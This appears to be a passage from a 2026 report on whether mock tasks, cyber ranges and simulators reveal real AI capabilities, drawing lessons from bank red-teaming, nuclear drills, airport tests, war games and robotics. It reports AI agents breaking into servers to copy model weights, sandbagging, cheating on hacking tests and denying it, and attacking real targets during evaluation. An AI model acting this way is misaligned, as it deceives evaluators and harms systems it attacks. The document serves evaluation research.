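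Air and colleagues (2026) recorded how far each run got, so their experiment shows how large this effect can be. The table shows what share of the runs without a refusal reached each stage, for three generations of one model family. All three models were copying an open model's weights, not their own.

| Model | Took control of the target | Copied the weights | Started the model server | Had a working copy |
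|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 (May 2025) | 100% | 22% | 11% | 6% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025) | 100% | 86% | 70% | 16% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | 97% | 97% | 94% | 81% |

The three models would have scored the same on a test of the break-in alone, but their results on the whole task differed by a factor of more than ten, and the main obstacle shifted from copying the weights to getting the copy to answer. Qwen3.5-122B, one of the open models, lost the most runs at a step that a suite of separate tasks would probably not include. Once the agent controlled the target, it was supposed to start a second agent to do the copying, but it did so in only 15 of the 30 runs that got that far.

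These results make the 2025 RepliBench scores look dated. Starting a copy on another machine was one of the stages where models did poorly then, but by early 2026 Opus 4.6 usually managed it on an easy target. The newer experiment didn't test whether agents could steal guarded weights, and nobody tried to remove the copies. The agents also bypassed one part of RepliBench, passing identity checks to buy a server, by breaking into a server instead. So failure at one part of a task is evidence that a model can't do the whole task only if the model has no way around that part.

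### The "even easier" argument

Many mock tasks are deliberately easier than the real act. If a model fails the easier task, evaluators can conclude that it could not do the real one, because on the capability curve given earlier, a harder task always has a lower chance of success at the same level of ability. A developer can use this reasoning in a safety case (a structured argument that a system is acceptably safe in a stated use) to claim that a model is unable to cause some serious harm.

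The argument is attractive because it doesn't need a realistic test. Removing the guards, naming the target and supplying the tools all strengthen it by making the mock task easier. But the mock task must be no harder than the real one in every respect that matters, and the model must fail because it lacks the ability. Evaluators also need enough runs to show that the model fails reliably. GPT-5 produced no working copies in 47 runs of the self-replication task. A model with a true success rate of 6 percent, the rate that Opus 4 achieved, would fail all 47 runs about one time in twenty. In a real setting where failed attempts had no consequences, such a model would more likely than not succeed within a dozen attempts.

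Weak prompts and tools are the most common reason to distrust a failure. AISI spent two weeks improving the instructions, tools and structure of an agent built on one leading model, and its success rate on a set of hacking tasks rose by nearly 10 percentage points. The improved agent also reached a 25 percent success rate while processing only about 13 percent as much text. Kirgis and colleagues find that scores can also be misleadingly low because of tool-use errors, which accounted for half or more of the failures on some benchmarks, and because graders commonly count refusals as failures.

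Failure at a mock task can quickly become outdated as evidence. The research organization RAND gave people chatbots from August 2025 and eight hours to solve a set of capture-the-flag exercises, hacking tests in which the task is to reach a hidden piece of information. They almost never solved the harder ones. A later RAND study, *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* (Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues, 2026), gave the same exercises to Claude Code, an agent that can run commands itself, using newer models. It solved each exercise in under an hour, and the whole set cost less than $20. The comparison can't show how much of the improvement came from the newer models and how much from using an agent. But anyone who took the earlier failures as evidence that novices couldn't carry out such attacks with AI would have been wrong within a year.

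A model can also fail because its budget is too small. AISI limits each task in its main set of hacking tests to 2.5 million tokens, the chunks of text that a model reads and writes, so that it can compare models over time. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* acknowledges that this limit understates what the newest models can do. AISI estimates that six of the tasks would take a human expert more than eight hours. GPT-5.5 solved five of them on every attempt within the limit, and solved the sixth on every attempt once AISI removed the limit.

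A model might also fail on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging. AISI found that models can do this when told to, sometimes subtly enough that automated monitors miss it, but by late 2025 it had not caught a model doing so unprompted in its tests. It also found that detection was less accurate on a more complex task with tools, where deliberate failures are harder to tell from real mistakes. Kirgis and colleagues cite a transcript from another group's test in which OpenAI's model o3 reasoned that a good result in physics would bring a penalty, so it should deliberately answer wrongly. Making the task easier does not rule out sandbagging, because a model can deliberately fail an easy task too.

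Some mock tasks are unintentionally harder than the real ones. *Measurement Without Validity* (Caban, 2026) describes a study that compared simulated customers with real people in a test of customer service agents. The tests with simulated customers underestimated the agents on the hardest tasks and overestimated them on moderately hard ones. An evaluator who assumed that simulated customers are always easier to deal with would therefore have been wrong about the hardest tasks.

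AISI avoided a similar mistake in April 2026, when it tested Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview on Cooling Tower, a simulated attack on a network that includes industrial equipment. The model failed, but it got stuck in the ordinary office part of the network, so *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* did not conclude that the model was bad at attacking industrial systems. A month later, AISI reported that a newer version of the model had completed Cooling Tower in 3 of 10 attempts.

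The hardest difference to account for is a route of attack that exists only in the real setting. A mock environment contains the routes its designers thought of, while a real organization also has forgotten servers, reused passwords and employees who can be tricked. The real organization is then harder to break into on average but easier at its weakest point, and an attacker needs only one route. Evaluators can reduce this problem by searching for other routes and testing them, but they can't show from within the mock environment that they have found them all.

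### What a success leaves open

Mock tasks are usually easier than the real act, so anyone who infers real capability from success at a mock task has to name the obstacles that the test left out and argue that they wouldn't stop the model.

The evaluator first has to know that the model used the skill being tested. Constantin (2026), in *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*, reports that AISI tested five leading models for cheating on hacking tasks. All five cheated, and most would not admit it when asked. Kirgis and colleagues give examples of agents that found the solutions to capture-the-flag exercises in blog posts. Agents can also pass some tests without using the skill or cheating. In a study that Caban cites, agents that did nothing passed 38 percent of a benchmark's airline booking tasks.

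AISI's cyber ranges are simulated networks that an agent attacks in many steps. They make such accidents less likely and also test how well a model connects the steps. In one range, The Last Ones, the agent has to steal sensitive data from a protected internal database on a simulated company network. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026) describes the attack as a chain of 32 steps in 9 groups, in which the agent explores the network, steals passwords, moves from machine to machine and works out how unfamiliar programs function. AISI estimates that a human expert would need 20 hours to complete it.

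In April 2026 Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to finish the range, in 3 of 10 attempts. It completed 22 of the 32 steps on average, compared with 16 for Claude Opus 4.6, the next best model. The newer version that solved Cooling Tower finished The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts, and GPT-5.5 finished it in 3 of 10.

AISI notes that the ranges have no active defenders, lack the defensive software that real networks often run, and don't penalize the model for actions that would set off an alarm. The model also starts with access to the network. AISI therefore limits its conclusion to small, weakly defended and vulnerable company networks that an attacker has already entered, and says it can't be sure about well-defended ones.

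A rough calculation shows how much the missing defenders could matter. Suppose that each of the 32 steps carries an independent chance d that somebody notices the agent and shuts it out. It then gets through undetected with probability

(1 − d)³².

If d is 2 percent, this is 52 percent. If d is 5 percent, it is 19 percent, which would cut a 60 percent success rate to about 12 percent. If d is 10 percent, the agent would almost always be caught. The ranges give a model no reason to avoid detection, so they provide no estimate of d for a model that is trying to avoid it.

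Real defenders may also be too slow for this calculation to apply. Air and colleagues cite a median of 10 days for organizations to detect an intrusion, while each copy in their experiment took 30 to 60 minutes, so an alarm read days later would not have stopped those agents. The lack of defenders in the test is therefore a serious objection to a claim about a bank with a round-the-clock security team, but a weak one to a claim about a small firm with no security team. Sperisen and colleagues want future tests to include active defenders, partly because AI may be making defenders more capable too. They add that such tests cost much more to build and that the results depend on the defenders' skill.

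Other obstacles missing from the mock environment need separate arguments. The targets in the self-replication experiment stored login details where a real website rarely would, so a real attacker would usually need further steps to take over the machine. The prompt also gave the agent the target's address, and the target had the expensive chips needed to run a large model. Air and colleagues think the main bottleneck for real self-replication would probably be finding machines on the open internet that have such chips and that an agent can break into. Their experiment didn't test this search, so Opus 4.6's 81 percent success rate applies only after an agent has found a suitable, poorly protected machine.

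Watching a model face the missing obstacles is one way to settle whether they would stop it. Nobody planned such a test, but AISI's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026) refers to recent incidents in which AI systems under evaluation attacked real targets, including Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

### AI agents on a live university network

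Researchers can also arrange such a check with the owner's consent. *Comparing AI Agents to Cybersecurity Professionals in Real-World Penetration Testing* (Lin, Jones and colleagues, 2025) tested ten security professionals and several AI agents on the computer science networks of a large research university, which had about 8,000 machines in use. Each professional received $2,000 and an account with a student's permissions, and had up to ten hours to look for security flaws. The researchers built their own agent software, ARTEMIS, which divides the work among many agents and checks their findings. They ran it for 16 hours but counted only the first ten hours. Each finding earned points for technical difficulty and severity.

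The ARTEMIS version that combined several models came second overall with 95.2 points, behind a professional who scored 111.4. That version submitted 11 findings, 9 of them valid, while most of the professionals submitted no false ones. The other version, which used only GPT-5, scored 53.2 and beat five of the ten professionals.

Lin and colleagues also ran GPT-5 on Cybench, a common mock test made up of capture-the-flag exercises, so its results there can be compared with its performance on the live network. GPT-5 solved 45.9 percent of the exercises with a simpler agent program called CyAgent and 48.6 percent with ARTEMIS, a difference that Lin and colleagues attribute to chance. On the live network, it scored 19.4 points with CyAgent and 53.2 with ARTEMIS. ARTEMIS helps most with planning and keeping track of a long search, which matter little in the Cybench exercises because each involves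 a single machine. An evaluator who relied on Cybench would have concluded that the choice of agent software hardly mattered and underestimated what GPT-5 could do with better software.

The order of the models also changed. With CyAgent, GPT-5 did better than Claude Sonnet 4 on Cybench but slightly worse on the live network. Each agent was run only once, so the reversal may be luck. Lin and colleagues say their samples are too small for proper statistical tests, and the same caution applies to the ranking against the professionals.

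Even on a real network, failure did not reliably show inability. Claude Code and another agent program, MAPTA, found nothing because they refused the task, although ARTEMIS ran on the same models without a refusal. OpenAI's Codex stopped after less than 20 minutes. Lin and colleagues then gave ARTEMIS hints of varying detail about four flaws that professionals had found and ARTEMIS had missed. It found each one at least once. This suggests that ARTEMIS had trouble recognizing where to look, but could carry out the attack once it knew.

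The live network also contained an unplanned route of a kind that a mock environment would probably lack. An old server's encryption was so outdated that modern browsers would not open its control page, and the professionals gave up on it. ARTEMIS, which works through typed commands, set its tool to ignore the problem and got in. Relying on text was a disadvantage on a Windows machine that eight of the ten professionals took over through a graphical remote-control page. ARTEMIS missed that flaw while reporting minor ones on the same system. A replica that contained only the flaws the professionals found would have left out the old server and made ARTEMIS look weaker than it was.

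This trial was still partly a mock environment, because the university's IT staff knew about it and approved suspicious actions that they would normally have blocked. It tested the agents on real, messy systems, but it provides no more evidence than AISI's ranges about how the agents would fare against people trying to stop them.

### Code that passes tests and code that people accept

Software engineering provides a safe way to check the same-task premise. In SWE-bench Verified, a widely used benchmark, a model receives a reported problem from a real open-source project and writes a change to the code. The change counts as a success if it passes automatic tests, whereas in the real project the maintainers decide whether to accept it. METR's *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026) compares the two standards. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, asked four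 maintainers of three of the projects to review 296 AI-written changes without telling them who had written each one. The changes addressed 95 problems and came from five models released between mid-2024 and late 2025.

Maintainers can also disagree with one another, so METR had them review 47 changes by human programmers that the projects had already accepted. They approved only 68 percent. METR treated that rate as a full score, so a model whose changes they approved 34 percent of the time scored 50 percent. On this adjusted scale, the models scored about 24 percentage points lower with the maintainers than on the automatic tests, compared with 35 points lower without the adjustment. Even allowing for the maintainers' inconsistency, about half of the changes that passed the tests would not have been accepted.

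An earlier METR comparison found a similar result on larger tasks. It covered 18 tasks and one model, and METR's own staff reviewed four changes that had passed the tests. They found none of the four ready to accept. The human solutions to those tasks altered more than 500 lines of code on average, compared with about 17 in the later study. Four changes are too few to give a rate, but the gap between passing tests and being acceptable could plausibly grow with the size of the task, since a longer change gives a reviewer more to object to.

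METR does not treat the gap as a limit on what the models can do. Each model got one attempt and no feedback, while a human programmer would normally revise the change after a review. Better instructions might also fix many of the style problems. The reviews were somewhat artificial too, because the maintainers were judging solutions to old problems without their usual automatic checks, and nothing they approved would go into the project.

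Automatic tests can also reject correct solutions. OpenAI found, in a review of coding benchmarks, that some tests are too strict because they check for one particular solution. METR looked for such errors in a small sample of changes that had failed the tests, and found a wrongly rejected change for only 1 of 27 problems. In the part of SWE-bench Verified that METR studied, then, the tests erred mostly by being too lenient.

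How far METR's gap applies to dangerous tasks depends on why the maintainers rejected the changes. Some changes didn't fix the problem or broke other parts of the program, and comparable faults could ruin an attack. Others worked but were badly written or ignored the project's conventions. An attacker doesn't need a maintainer's approval, and a messy program that steals a password does as much harm as a tidy one. A benchmark score may therefore overstate a model's usefulness to a criminal by much less than it overstates its usefulness to a software company.

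## How security exercises stage attacks on real systems

AI agents faced no active defenders in AISI's cyber ranges or the university trial. Banks, nuclear plants, airports and armies rehearse attacks to learn how a real one would go when somebody is trying to stop it. These rehearsals often take place at the actual site or on the actual network, against the people who guard it.

### Keeping the act real

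A security exercise typically keeps the setting and the act of an attack real and makes only the consequence harmless, whereas a written scenario fakes all three. For example, a tester carries an inert bomb through a working airport checkpoint, or hired hackers break into a bank's network and stop when they reach an agreed file. Because the tester goes through the same checkpoint a smuggler would, nobody has to argue that the setting is realistic. The remaining doubts mostly concern how the testers differ from real attackers and what the defenders know.

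Organizers set rules of engagement in advance for what each side may do, including which systems are off limits and when an attack must stop. A referee group has inside knowledge of the exercise and can intervene. The military calls this group a white cell, and banks call it a control team or control group. In a war game, the group also decides what a simulated weapon would have hit.

Every exercise still differs from a real attack in ways its organizers know about. These differences are called exercise artificialities, and the organizers have to declare them in their findings. A reader who doesn't know that the guards had two weeks' warning, for example, will overestimate how well they would handle a real attack.

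### Break-ins at banks

The Bank of England and the European Central Bank (ECB) have similar testing schemes, called CBEST and TIBER-EU, in which hired experts known as the red team play the attackers. Under the ECB's *TIBER-EU Framework* (2025), the red team attacks live production systems, the ones the bank uses for its daily business, and bases its methods on intelligence about likely attackers. The ECB also wants the test kept secret from the bank's defenders, known as the blue team, and only a small control team inside the bank knows about it.

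The Bank of England (2024) uses live systems to get an accurate picture of how well banks detect and respond to an intruder. Testing a copy of the network could reveal a software flaw, but not whether the person on duty would take an alarm seriously.

Testing live systems could also interrupt payments or damage records. CREST, an accreditation body for security testers, describes a similar scheme in which the bank controls the test throughout and can order a pause if it fears damage to a system.

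According to American Banker's *UK cyber tests show banks' struggle with cybersecurity basics*, the 2025 review of CBEST results found that firms often failed to configure their systems securely and lacked strong cryptographic practices. A commentator in Professional Security's *Bank of England on cyber defences* cites 469 successful tactics across 13 tests, or about 36 per test. A success rate can't be calculated without also knowing how many tactics failed. The commentator also calls the tests "limited point in time assessments", since a bank may change its systems the following month.

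A successful break-in is strong evidence about the bank tested, because it happened on the real network against defenders who had no warning. A failed one is weaker evidence, because the red team has to obey the law and avoid damage, while a criminal could bribe an employee or threaten the employee's family.

Results from several banks are also a poor guide to banks in general. The Bank of England's *CBEST Threat Intelligence-Led Assessments* explains that regulators choose firms based on current regulatory priorities, accept some volunteers, and may request a test after an incident. Banks that have just had an incident could easily be weaker than average, and volunteers could be stronger.

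The test is not a complete surprise, because defenders can guess when one is due. European Union law requires significant banks to undergo such a test at least every three years, according to A&O Shearman's *ECB publishes TIBER-EU SSM implementation guide under DORA* (2025). A defender who spots an intruder around that time may work harder to impress the examiners, or may relax because the intruder is probably harmless.

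### Raids on nuclear plants

American nuclear plants get much more warning. In a force-on-force inspection, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) stages a mock commando raid on a working plant. The attackers try to reach a target set and pretend to destroy it. A target set is the smallest combination of equipment or operator actions whose loss would probably cause serious damage to the nuclear fuel. The NRC's *Frequently Asked Questions About Force-on-Force Security Exercises at Nuclear Power Plants* explains that the plant keeps its normal guard force on duty while a second force takes part in the exercise, so a real attacker couldn't take advantage of the mock raid.

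According to a 2026 NRC staff paper, inspectors spend a week touring the site and preparing scenarios, then return two weeks later for the exercises. In between, the mock attackers rehearse, and the plant can object to anything it considers unrealistic or beyond the design-basis threat, the official description of the attackers it must be able to defeat. Both sides use laser equipment and weapons that fire blanks.

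The inspectors rate the exercise effective if the guards protect the target set and ineffective if the attackers "destroy" all of it. They can also rate an exercise indeterminate when an anomaly, such as a serious mistake by the referees, has skewed the result. AI evaluators could use a similar rating. The faulty tasks that Kirgis and colleagues found in τ-Bench Airline were counted as agent failures, when they should have counted as no result.

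In 2025 the NRC ran 33 of these exercises and rated 30 effective, one marginal and two ineffective, according to its *Report to Congress on the Security Inspection Program for Commercial Power Reactors*. Plants did much worse in the 1990s. According to Lyman's *The NRC is Regulating Nuclear Security like it's September 10, 2001* (2026), mock attackers achieved their objective at 27 of the 57 plants tested by 1998, although the owners had strengthened security beforehand.

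Advance warning presumably helps the guards, so it makes a failure stronger evidence of how they would do in a real attack and a success weaker evidence. The 1990s results suggest that an unannounced attack would have succeeded at nearly half of those plants or more, if the attackers were as capable as the mock ones. The 2025 results show that a prepared guard force can usually stop an attack of the agreed kind, but they provide little evidence of how a tired night shift would cope with an unscheduled attack.

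Lyman, a critic of the NRC at the Union of Concerned Scientists, accepts that security has improved significantly since the 1990s. The size of the improvement is unclear from the figures, because the older ones count plants while the newer ones count exercises, and a plant that faces several exercises has several chances to fail. The NRC also supplied the attackers in the 1990s, whereas the industry now manages the teams they come from. An earlier NRC inquiry examined concerns that Wackenhut, a company involved in supplying mock attackers, also guarded about half of the country's nuclear plants. The NRC responds to such concerns by separating the attackers from the plant's guards and barring attackers from exercises at their home sites.

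According to the Union of Concerned Scientists' *The NRC's Security Inspections at Nuclear Power Plants are Again under Attack*, the exercises are also artificial because the rules strictly limit how much an insider can help plan the attack. This limit favors the guards, as advance warning does. The effect of using blank ammunition is harder to judge, because attackers and guards who don't expect to die may both take risks they would avoid under real fire.

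In April 2026 the NRC's commissioners decided to change the program. *Staff Requirements* (Safford, 2026) gives plants a larger role in writing the scenarios and describes the outcomes as ways to learn and correct weaknesses. After the current three-year cycle, the NRC will only observe exercises that plants run themselves. The NRC's *Backgrounder on Realizing Efficiencies in the Reactor Security Inspection Program* says that the wider changes to security inspections keep the same goals while using about half the resources. Lyman objects that plants could tilt the exercises in their own favor. A plant-run exercise may still train guards well, but it is weaker evidence of their ability because the plant designs the attack and wants its guards to win.

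### Fake bombs at airports

Power Magazine's *Nuclear Power Plant Security Forces Fare Better on Inspections than TSA Agents* compares one failure in 23 security exercises at nuclear plants in 2014 with a reported failure rate of 95 percent in tests of airport screeners. The article acknowledges that the methods differed. Plant guards know which week the attack will come, while the airport tests were covert, which may explain much of the gap.

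In May 2015, John Roth, inspector general of the Department of Homeland Security, told Congress that investigators had tried to take simulated explosives and weapons through checkpoints staffed by the department's Transportation Security Administration (TSA), The Washington Times (2015) reported. In June, the newspaper reported that screeners had failed 67 of 70 tests. If those tests were typical, the screeners' true detection rate was probably below about 12 percent, even allowing for chance.

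The official results are secret, so outsiders can't check that figure or see how the investigators hid the items. But Defense Daily's *TSA's Own Covert Testing Showed Failures, DHS IG Says* reports that the TSA's internal tests had produced similar results. In September Roth's office finished a report on covert tests at eight airports, and Roth (2015) testified that the results were disappointing and consistent across all of them.

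Roth also testified that the testers had no special knowledge or training. That strengthens the finding, because a trained smuggler should do at least as well as an untrained auditor. Other differences between the tests and a real attack could weaken it. An inert bomb may look right on an X-ray but lack the chemical traces that a swab would pick up from a real one. A tester who risks little if caught may also seem calmer than someone about to commit murder.

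In a reply quoted by Techdirt, the TSA said that the tests had examined only a "discrete segment" of its capabilities and that the system as a whole remained effective. Roth answered that the tests had examined checkpoint operations as a whole and had found failures in the technology, the procedures and the staff's work. That is a good answer about checkpoints, but Roth also said that the tests accurately reflected the effectiveness of aviation security in its totality. The tests can't establish that, because government auditors aren't on any watch list and so the tests couldn't measure whether watch lists work. The tests don't support the TSA's claim that the whole system was effective either.

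### A war game with a restart

The Millennium Challenge 2002 war game combined live troops with simulated ones, whereas the airport tests were almost entirely real. The US Joint Forces Command ran the game over three weeks, with 13,500 service members and a budget of $250 million, to assess a new style of warfare that relied on superior information to win quickly. Zenko's *Millennium Challenge* (2015), the fullest account of the game, describes a Blue team of 350 people who represented the American forces of 2007. A Red team of 90, led by the retired Marine general Paul Van Riper, played a hostile state in the Persian Gulf.

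Van Riper expected an American attack and struck first, with missiles and speedboats full of explosives. Within about ten minutes, 19 simulated American ships had sunk, including an aircraft carrier. Real paratroopers and marines were waiting to rehearse a landing, and their aircraft were available for only 36 hours, so General Buck Kernan, the head of the command, told the white cell to refloat the fleet.

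The white cell then also barred Red from shooting at Blue's transport aircraft, made it move air defenses into the open, and refused its request to use chemical weapons. Van Riper gave up command after six days, and Blue then achieved most of its objectives.

Van Riper (2002), in *Opposition Force Senior Mentor's Observations of Millennium Challenge 2002*, concluded that the organizers had decided the result by 31 July at the latest. He estimated how much each restriction would affect an assessment of the new concepts. Some artificialities were in Blue's equipment. Blue fired 67 more interceptor missiles than would have existed in 2007, even if the first planned batch had arrived a year early, so Van Riper warned against drawing any conclusions from its success at missile defense.

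The organizers defended themselves at a press briefing, *Gen. Kernan And Maj. Gen. Cash Discuss Millennium Challenge's Lessons Learned* (2002). Kernan explained that the live ships had to keep to peacetime training lanes, and the simulation had moved the virtual fleet to match their positions. This put the fleet within sight of shore, when the Navy would normally have stayed over the horizon. The organizers had also switched off the simulated ships' self-defense systems because they kept attacking civilian traffic. On this account, the sinking resulted partly from how the simulation was run.

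Van Riper's report contains a partial test of that defense. A naval expert learned that a fault in the model had kept Blue's missiles from shooting down Red's air-launched missiles. The expert removed every hit by the air-launched missiles, which lowered the estimated losses by only one ship. This suggests that the fault did not decide the battle, but the correction did not account for the fleet's position near the shore. The 19 sunk ships are therefore good evidence that such an attack could be dangerous, but they do not reliably indicate how many ships a real fleet would lose.

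Another finding depends less on the simulated ships, because it concerns a failure that happened before the first missile was launched. Major General Dean Cash, who directed the experiment, said that Blue's staff had no idea the attack was coming, although they had a new intelligence system that was supposed to warn them. In his report, Van Riper also asked why that system had missed Red's preparations. The two sides disagreed about most of the game, but both saw this as a failure.

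The restart and the later restrictions did very different damage, though the dispute tends to treat them as one issue. In Jones's *How the U.S. military lost a $250 million war game in minutes*, Zenko defends the restart, saying that the command had to keep a large and complex exercise going. Restarting loses no evidence if the first result stays in the record and is given its full weight, though Jones notes that the official report called the loss of the carrier group only "moderately unsuccessful". The restrictions are much harder to defend. Kernan denied that anyone had fixed the outcome in advance, but in its final report, which Zenko quotes, the command admitted that the limits on Red led to a scripted ending and ensured a Blue victory. That victory is therefore no evidence that the new style of warfare works. Anderson and Dilegge (2015) say in *Six Rules for Wargaming* that wargaming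 teachers use the game as an example of how not to design one.

### What AI evaluators can borrow

Evaluators could easily adopt Van Riper's way of reporting by listing each known difference between the mock environment and the real setting, with its likely direction and size. They could also record every restart. If an agent escapes from a test network, then stays inside on a second run after the evaluators repair the hole, reporting only the second run would repeat the worst fault of Millennium Challenge.

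The methods that keep an exercise safe are harder to transfer to AI tests, which often reverse the roles. At a bank or an airport, the defenders are under test, and the attackers are trusted people who know that the attack is an exercise. In a propensity test, the AI model under test is the potential attacker, so evaluators need safeguards that work even if the model tries to cause harm. An inert bomb is a safeguard of this kind because it can't explode, whoever holds it. A rule of engagement is not, because it protects a bank only if the attackers follow it.

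Planted credentials are a safeguard of this kind. An evaluator could leave a password among the files that a company's coding agent uses for its ordinary work. Using the password would open an empty account and set off an alarm. An agent that logged in with it would have done so on a real system, without causing anyone a loss. But the test would reveal only this first step, since an empty account has nothing to steal. The evaluator would also have to restrict the agent's access to anything else it could use to do harm, such as the company's email. Another option is to give the agent read-only access to live services, although it could still leak what it reads.

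Instructions are more useful in capability tests than in propensity tests. Lin and colleagues wanted to know what their agents could do, so they could tell the agents to attack the university's network and stay within set limits, much as a bank would brief a human red team to keep its attack safe. In a propensity test, the model would learn from the same briefing that it was being tested and what the evaluators wanted to see, which would spoil the measurement.

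Stop orders raise a similar problem. A bank's control team can telephone the red team and expect it to stop. Evaluators can cut off an agent without its cooperation, but they have to notice the danger in time, and the agent must not be able to interfere with the cutoff. If an agent acts every five seconds and a person needs two minutes to recognize what it is doing, the agent will take 24 more actions in that time.

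A bank also has reasons to trust its red team before the test begins. The testers have signed contracts and could go to prison if they kept what they stole. They also have a record of earlier work, while a new model has nothing comparable.

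## How robotics measures the gap between simulation and reality

Roboticists also test in artificial settings, but they can usually repeat the task on a real robot and count how often the simulator's results were correct. Real runs are slow, somebody has to put the objects back each time, and a bad policy can damage the robot, so researchers do much of their testing in simulators. (A policy is the program, now usually a neural network, that turns sensor readings into movements.) They call the difference between simulation and reality the reality gap.

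### Three responses to the gap

One response is to match the simulator to measurements, as Li, Hsu and colleagues (2024) did for two common robot arms in *Evaluating Real-World Robot Manipulation Policies in Simulation*. They took commands recorded from a real arm, replayed them in the simulator, and compared the simulated gripper's path with the recorded one. A search program then adjusted the stiffness and damping of the simulated joints until the two paths matched as closely as possible. Before the adjustment, commands that had picked up a real can of Coke missed the simulated can. To match appearance, Li and colleagues put a photograph of the real room behind the simulated objects and copied real colors and textures onto the objects and the arm.

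Making only part of a simulation more realistic may not improve it as a test. Li and colleagues compared three policies that opened and closed drawers, and the simulator ranked them better only when the background, the drawer and the arm were all corrected. Correcting only the background, or only the drawer and the arm, did not improve the ranking, and correcting the background and the drawer but not the arm made it worse. Li and colleagues suspect that inconsistencies within a scene disrupt the policies. If so, evaluators who add lifelike emails to an otherwise crude mock company may not get a better test.

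Matching a simulator to reality requires measuring the real thing. Where that is impractical, researchers can use domain randomization, which varies whatever the simulator may have wrong. In 2017 Josh Tobin and colleagues trained a network to locate objects using simulated images with random colors, textures, lighting and camera positions. None of the images looked real, but the network located real objects to within about 1.5 centimeters. The idea is that a network that works across enough simulated variations should also work in the real world, as if it were another variation.

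Li and colleagues tested policies with randomization, averaging each policy's results over many altered scenes. On three tasks, the averaged results had a mean correlation of 0.778 with real performance, compared with 0.924 for the matched simulator. Randomization did slightly better on one task and much worse on the drawers (0.486 against 0.942). Some policies were sensitive to appearance, and the altered scenes looked less like the real one than the matched scenes did.

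Nick Jakobi, who evolved controllers for small robots in the 1990s, proposed simulating only what the behavior should depend on. The designer first lists those features of the robot's interaction with the world. For a wall-following robot, the list might include the fact that its distance sensor reads higher near a wall. The simulator models these features with a little random variation, so that the controller tolerates small errors. Everything else in the simulator varies wildly from trial to trial, so controllers that rely on any of it fail and are eliminated. Jakobi's method needs much less realism than matching does, but the designer has to know in advance what the behavior should depend on. This is harder to know for an AI agent, because evaluators often don't know which details of a situation affect its choices.

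### Running the same policies in both places

Researchers measure how well results transfer by running several policies on matching tasks in simulation and in reality, then correlating the scores. This correlation is an ecological validity in Brunswik's original sense.

In *Sim2Real Predictivity*, Kadian, Truong and colleagues (2019) tested how well simulation predicts the real performance of robots that find their way across a room. They scanned a laboratory with three layouts of cardboard obstacles, built a copy of each in a simulator, and ran nine navigation models on the same routes in both, for 810 runs. With the simulator set up as in a 2019 research competition, the correlation between simulated and real success rates was only 0.18. Nearly every model succeeded almost every time in the simulator, but their real success rates varied widely.

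The main cause was that a simulated robot slid along any wall it hit, and the models had learned to use this as a shortcut. The real robot stopped when it touched something. Kadian and colleagues then tried 22 combinations of simulator settings and found that the correlation was highest, at 0.844, with sliding turned off and no random error in the robot's movements. The competition had not used random error either, so turning off sliding accounts for the improvement. Because they chose the best setting using the same nine models that they then scored, 0.844 is probably too high an estimate for new models. But turning off sliding matches how the real robot behaves, so the improvement is unlikely to be a fluke.

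Evaluators can't assume that a simulator's high correlation with real results in one setup will carry over to another. Li and colleagues released their simulated tasks as a collection called SIMPLER. *A Practical Recipe Towards Improving Sim-and-Real Correlation for VLA Evaluation* (2026) describes a test of SIMPLER and two other simulators with newer policies, new tasks and a different robot, checked against 1,115 real runs. SIMPLER's average correlation was 0.40, far below the 0.924 that Li and colleagues had found. REALM, a newer simulator, reached 0.79. Each correlation rests on only five policies, so the exact figures are uncertain.

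Correlation also does not reveal errors that affect every policy. *SO-101 Bench* (Hickok, 2026) built a simulated copy of a tabletop with a cheap robot arm, then ran five policies on the same 45 arrangements of objects in simulation and on the real arm. One policy was an agent in which the language model GPT-6.1 Sol wrote code to control the arm and left grasping to another policy, Galaxea 0.5.

| Policy | Successes in simulation (of 45) | Successes on the real arm (of 45) | Difference in percentage points |
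|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol with Galaxea 0.5 | 38 | 29 | 20 |
| Galaxea 0.5 | 30 | 24 | 13 |
| GR00T N1.7 | 25 | 11 | 31 |
| π0.5 | 22 | 8 | 31 |
| MolmoAct2-SO101 | 11 | 7 | 9 |

The simulator ranked all five policies correctly. An uninformative simulator would do that by chance once in 120 times, although the bottom two policies were only one real success apart. But it overestimated every policy, by between 9 and 31 points, so subtracting the same number from every score would not correct them. One of the mundane causes was that the real plastic bin was much lighter than the simulated one, and the arm often knocked it out of place.

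Hickok recommends treating the simulated success rates as upper bounds. This fits these five policies, but it is not a safe rule for simulators in general. *Evaluating Gemini Robotics Policies in a Veo World Simulator* (Gemini Robotics Team, Google DeepMind, 2025) used a video-generating model as the simulator and checked it against more than 1,600 real trials. This simulator also ranked policies well, but its predicted success rates were too low. Anyone arguing that the differences between a simulator and reality are harmless therefore needs to measure the direction of the simulator's error, not assume it.

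A policy can score similarly in simulation and reality but behave differently. In one task from *X2Real* (2026), a policy put a spoon in a bowl in 100 percent of real runs and 80 percent of simulated ones, but it did so in different ways. *WorldFailBench* (2026) evaluates seven learned simulators, which predict the next camera images from a robot's actions. It reports that they poorly reproduced the stages at which policies fail, and that measuring agreement on outcomes did not reveal this problem.

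Some learned simulators hardly recognize failure. In *World Models Dream of Success*, Xu, Hu and colleagues (2026) altered successful sequences of robot actions and ran them to see which failed. They then gave 484 failing sequences from one set of tasks to a released model that predicts how well an action will turn out. The model scored 79 percent of them above the halfway mark, and its average scores for successes and failures were almost identical. Further training on examples of failure reduced the share of failing sequences scored above the halfway mark to 30 percent, but it also raised the share of successes mistaken for failures from about 31 percent to 38 percent.

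The auditor model in a Petri audit could have a similar weakness. If it tends to report that commands worked, the agent will seem more capable than it is.

### Correcting the score with paired trials

If a simulator's error is unknown but measurable, a few real trials can correct it. Badithela, Snyder and colleagues (2025), in *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators*, adapted a statistical method called prediction-powered inference for this purpose. The tester runs a policy many times in simulation, then runs a small, random sample of tasks in both places. In its simplest form, the corrected estimate is

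average simulated score + average of (real score − simulated score) over the pairs.

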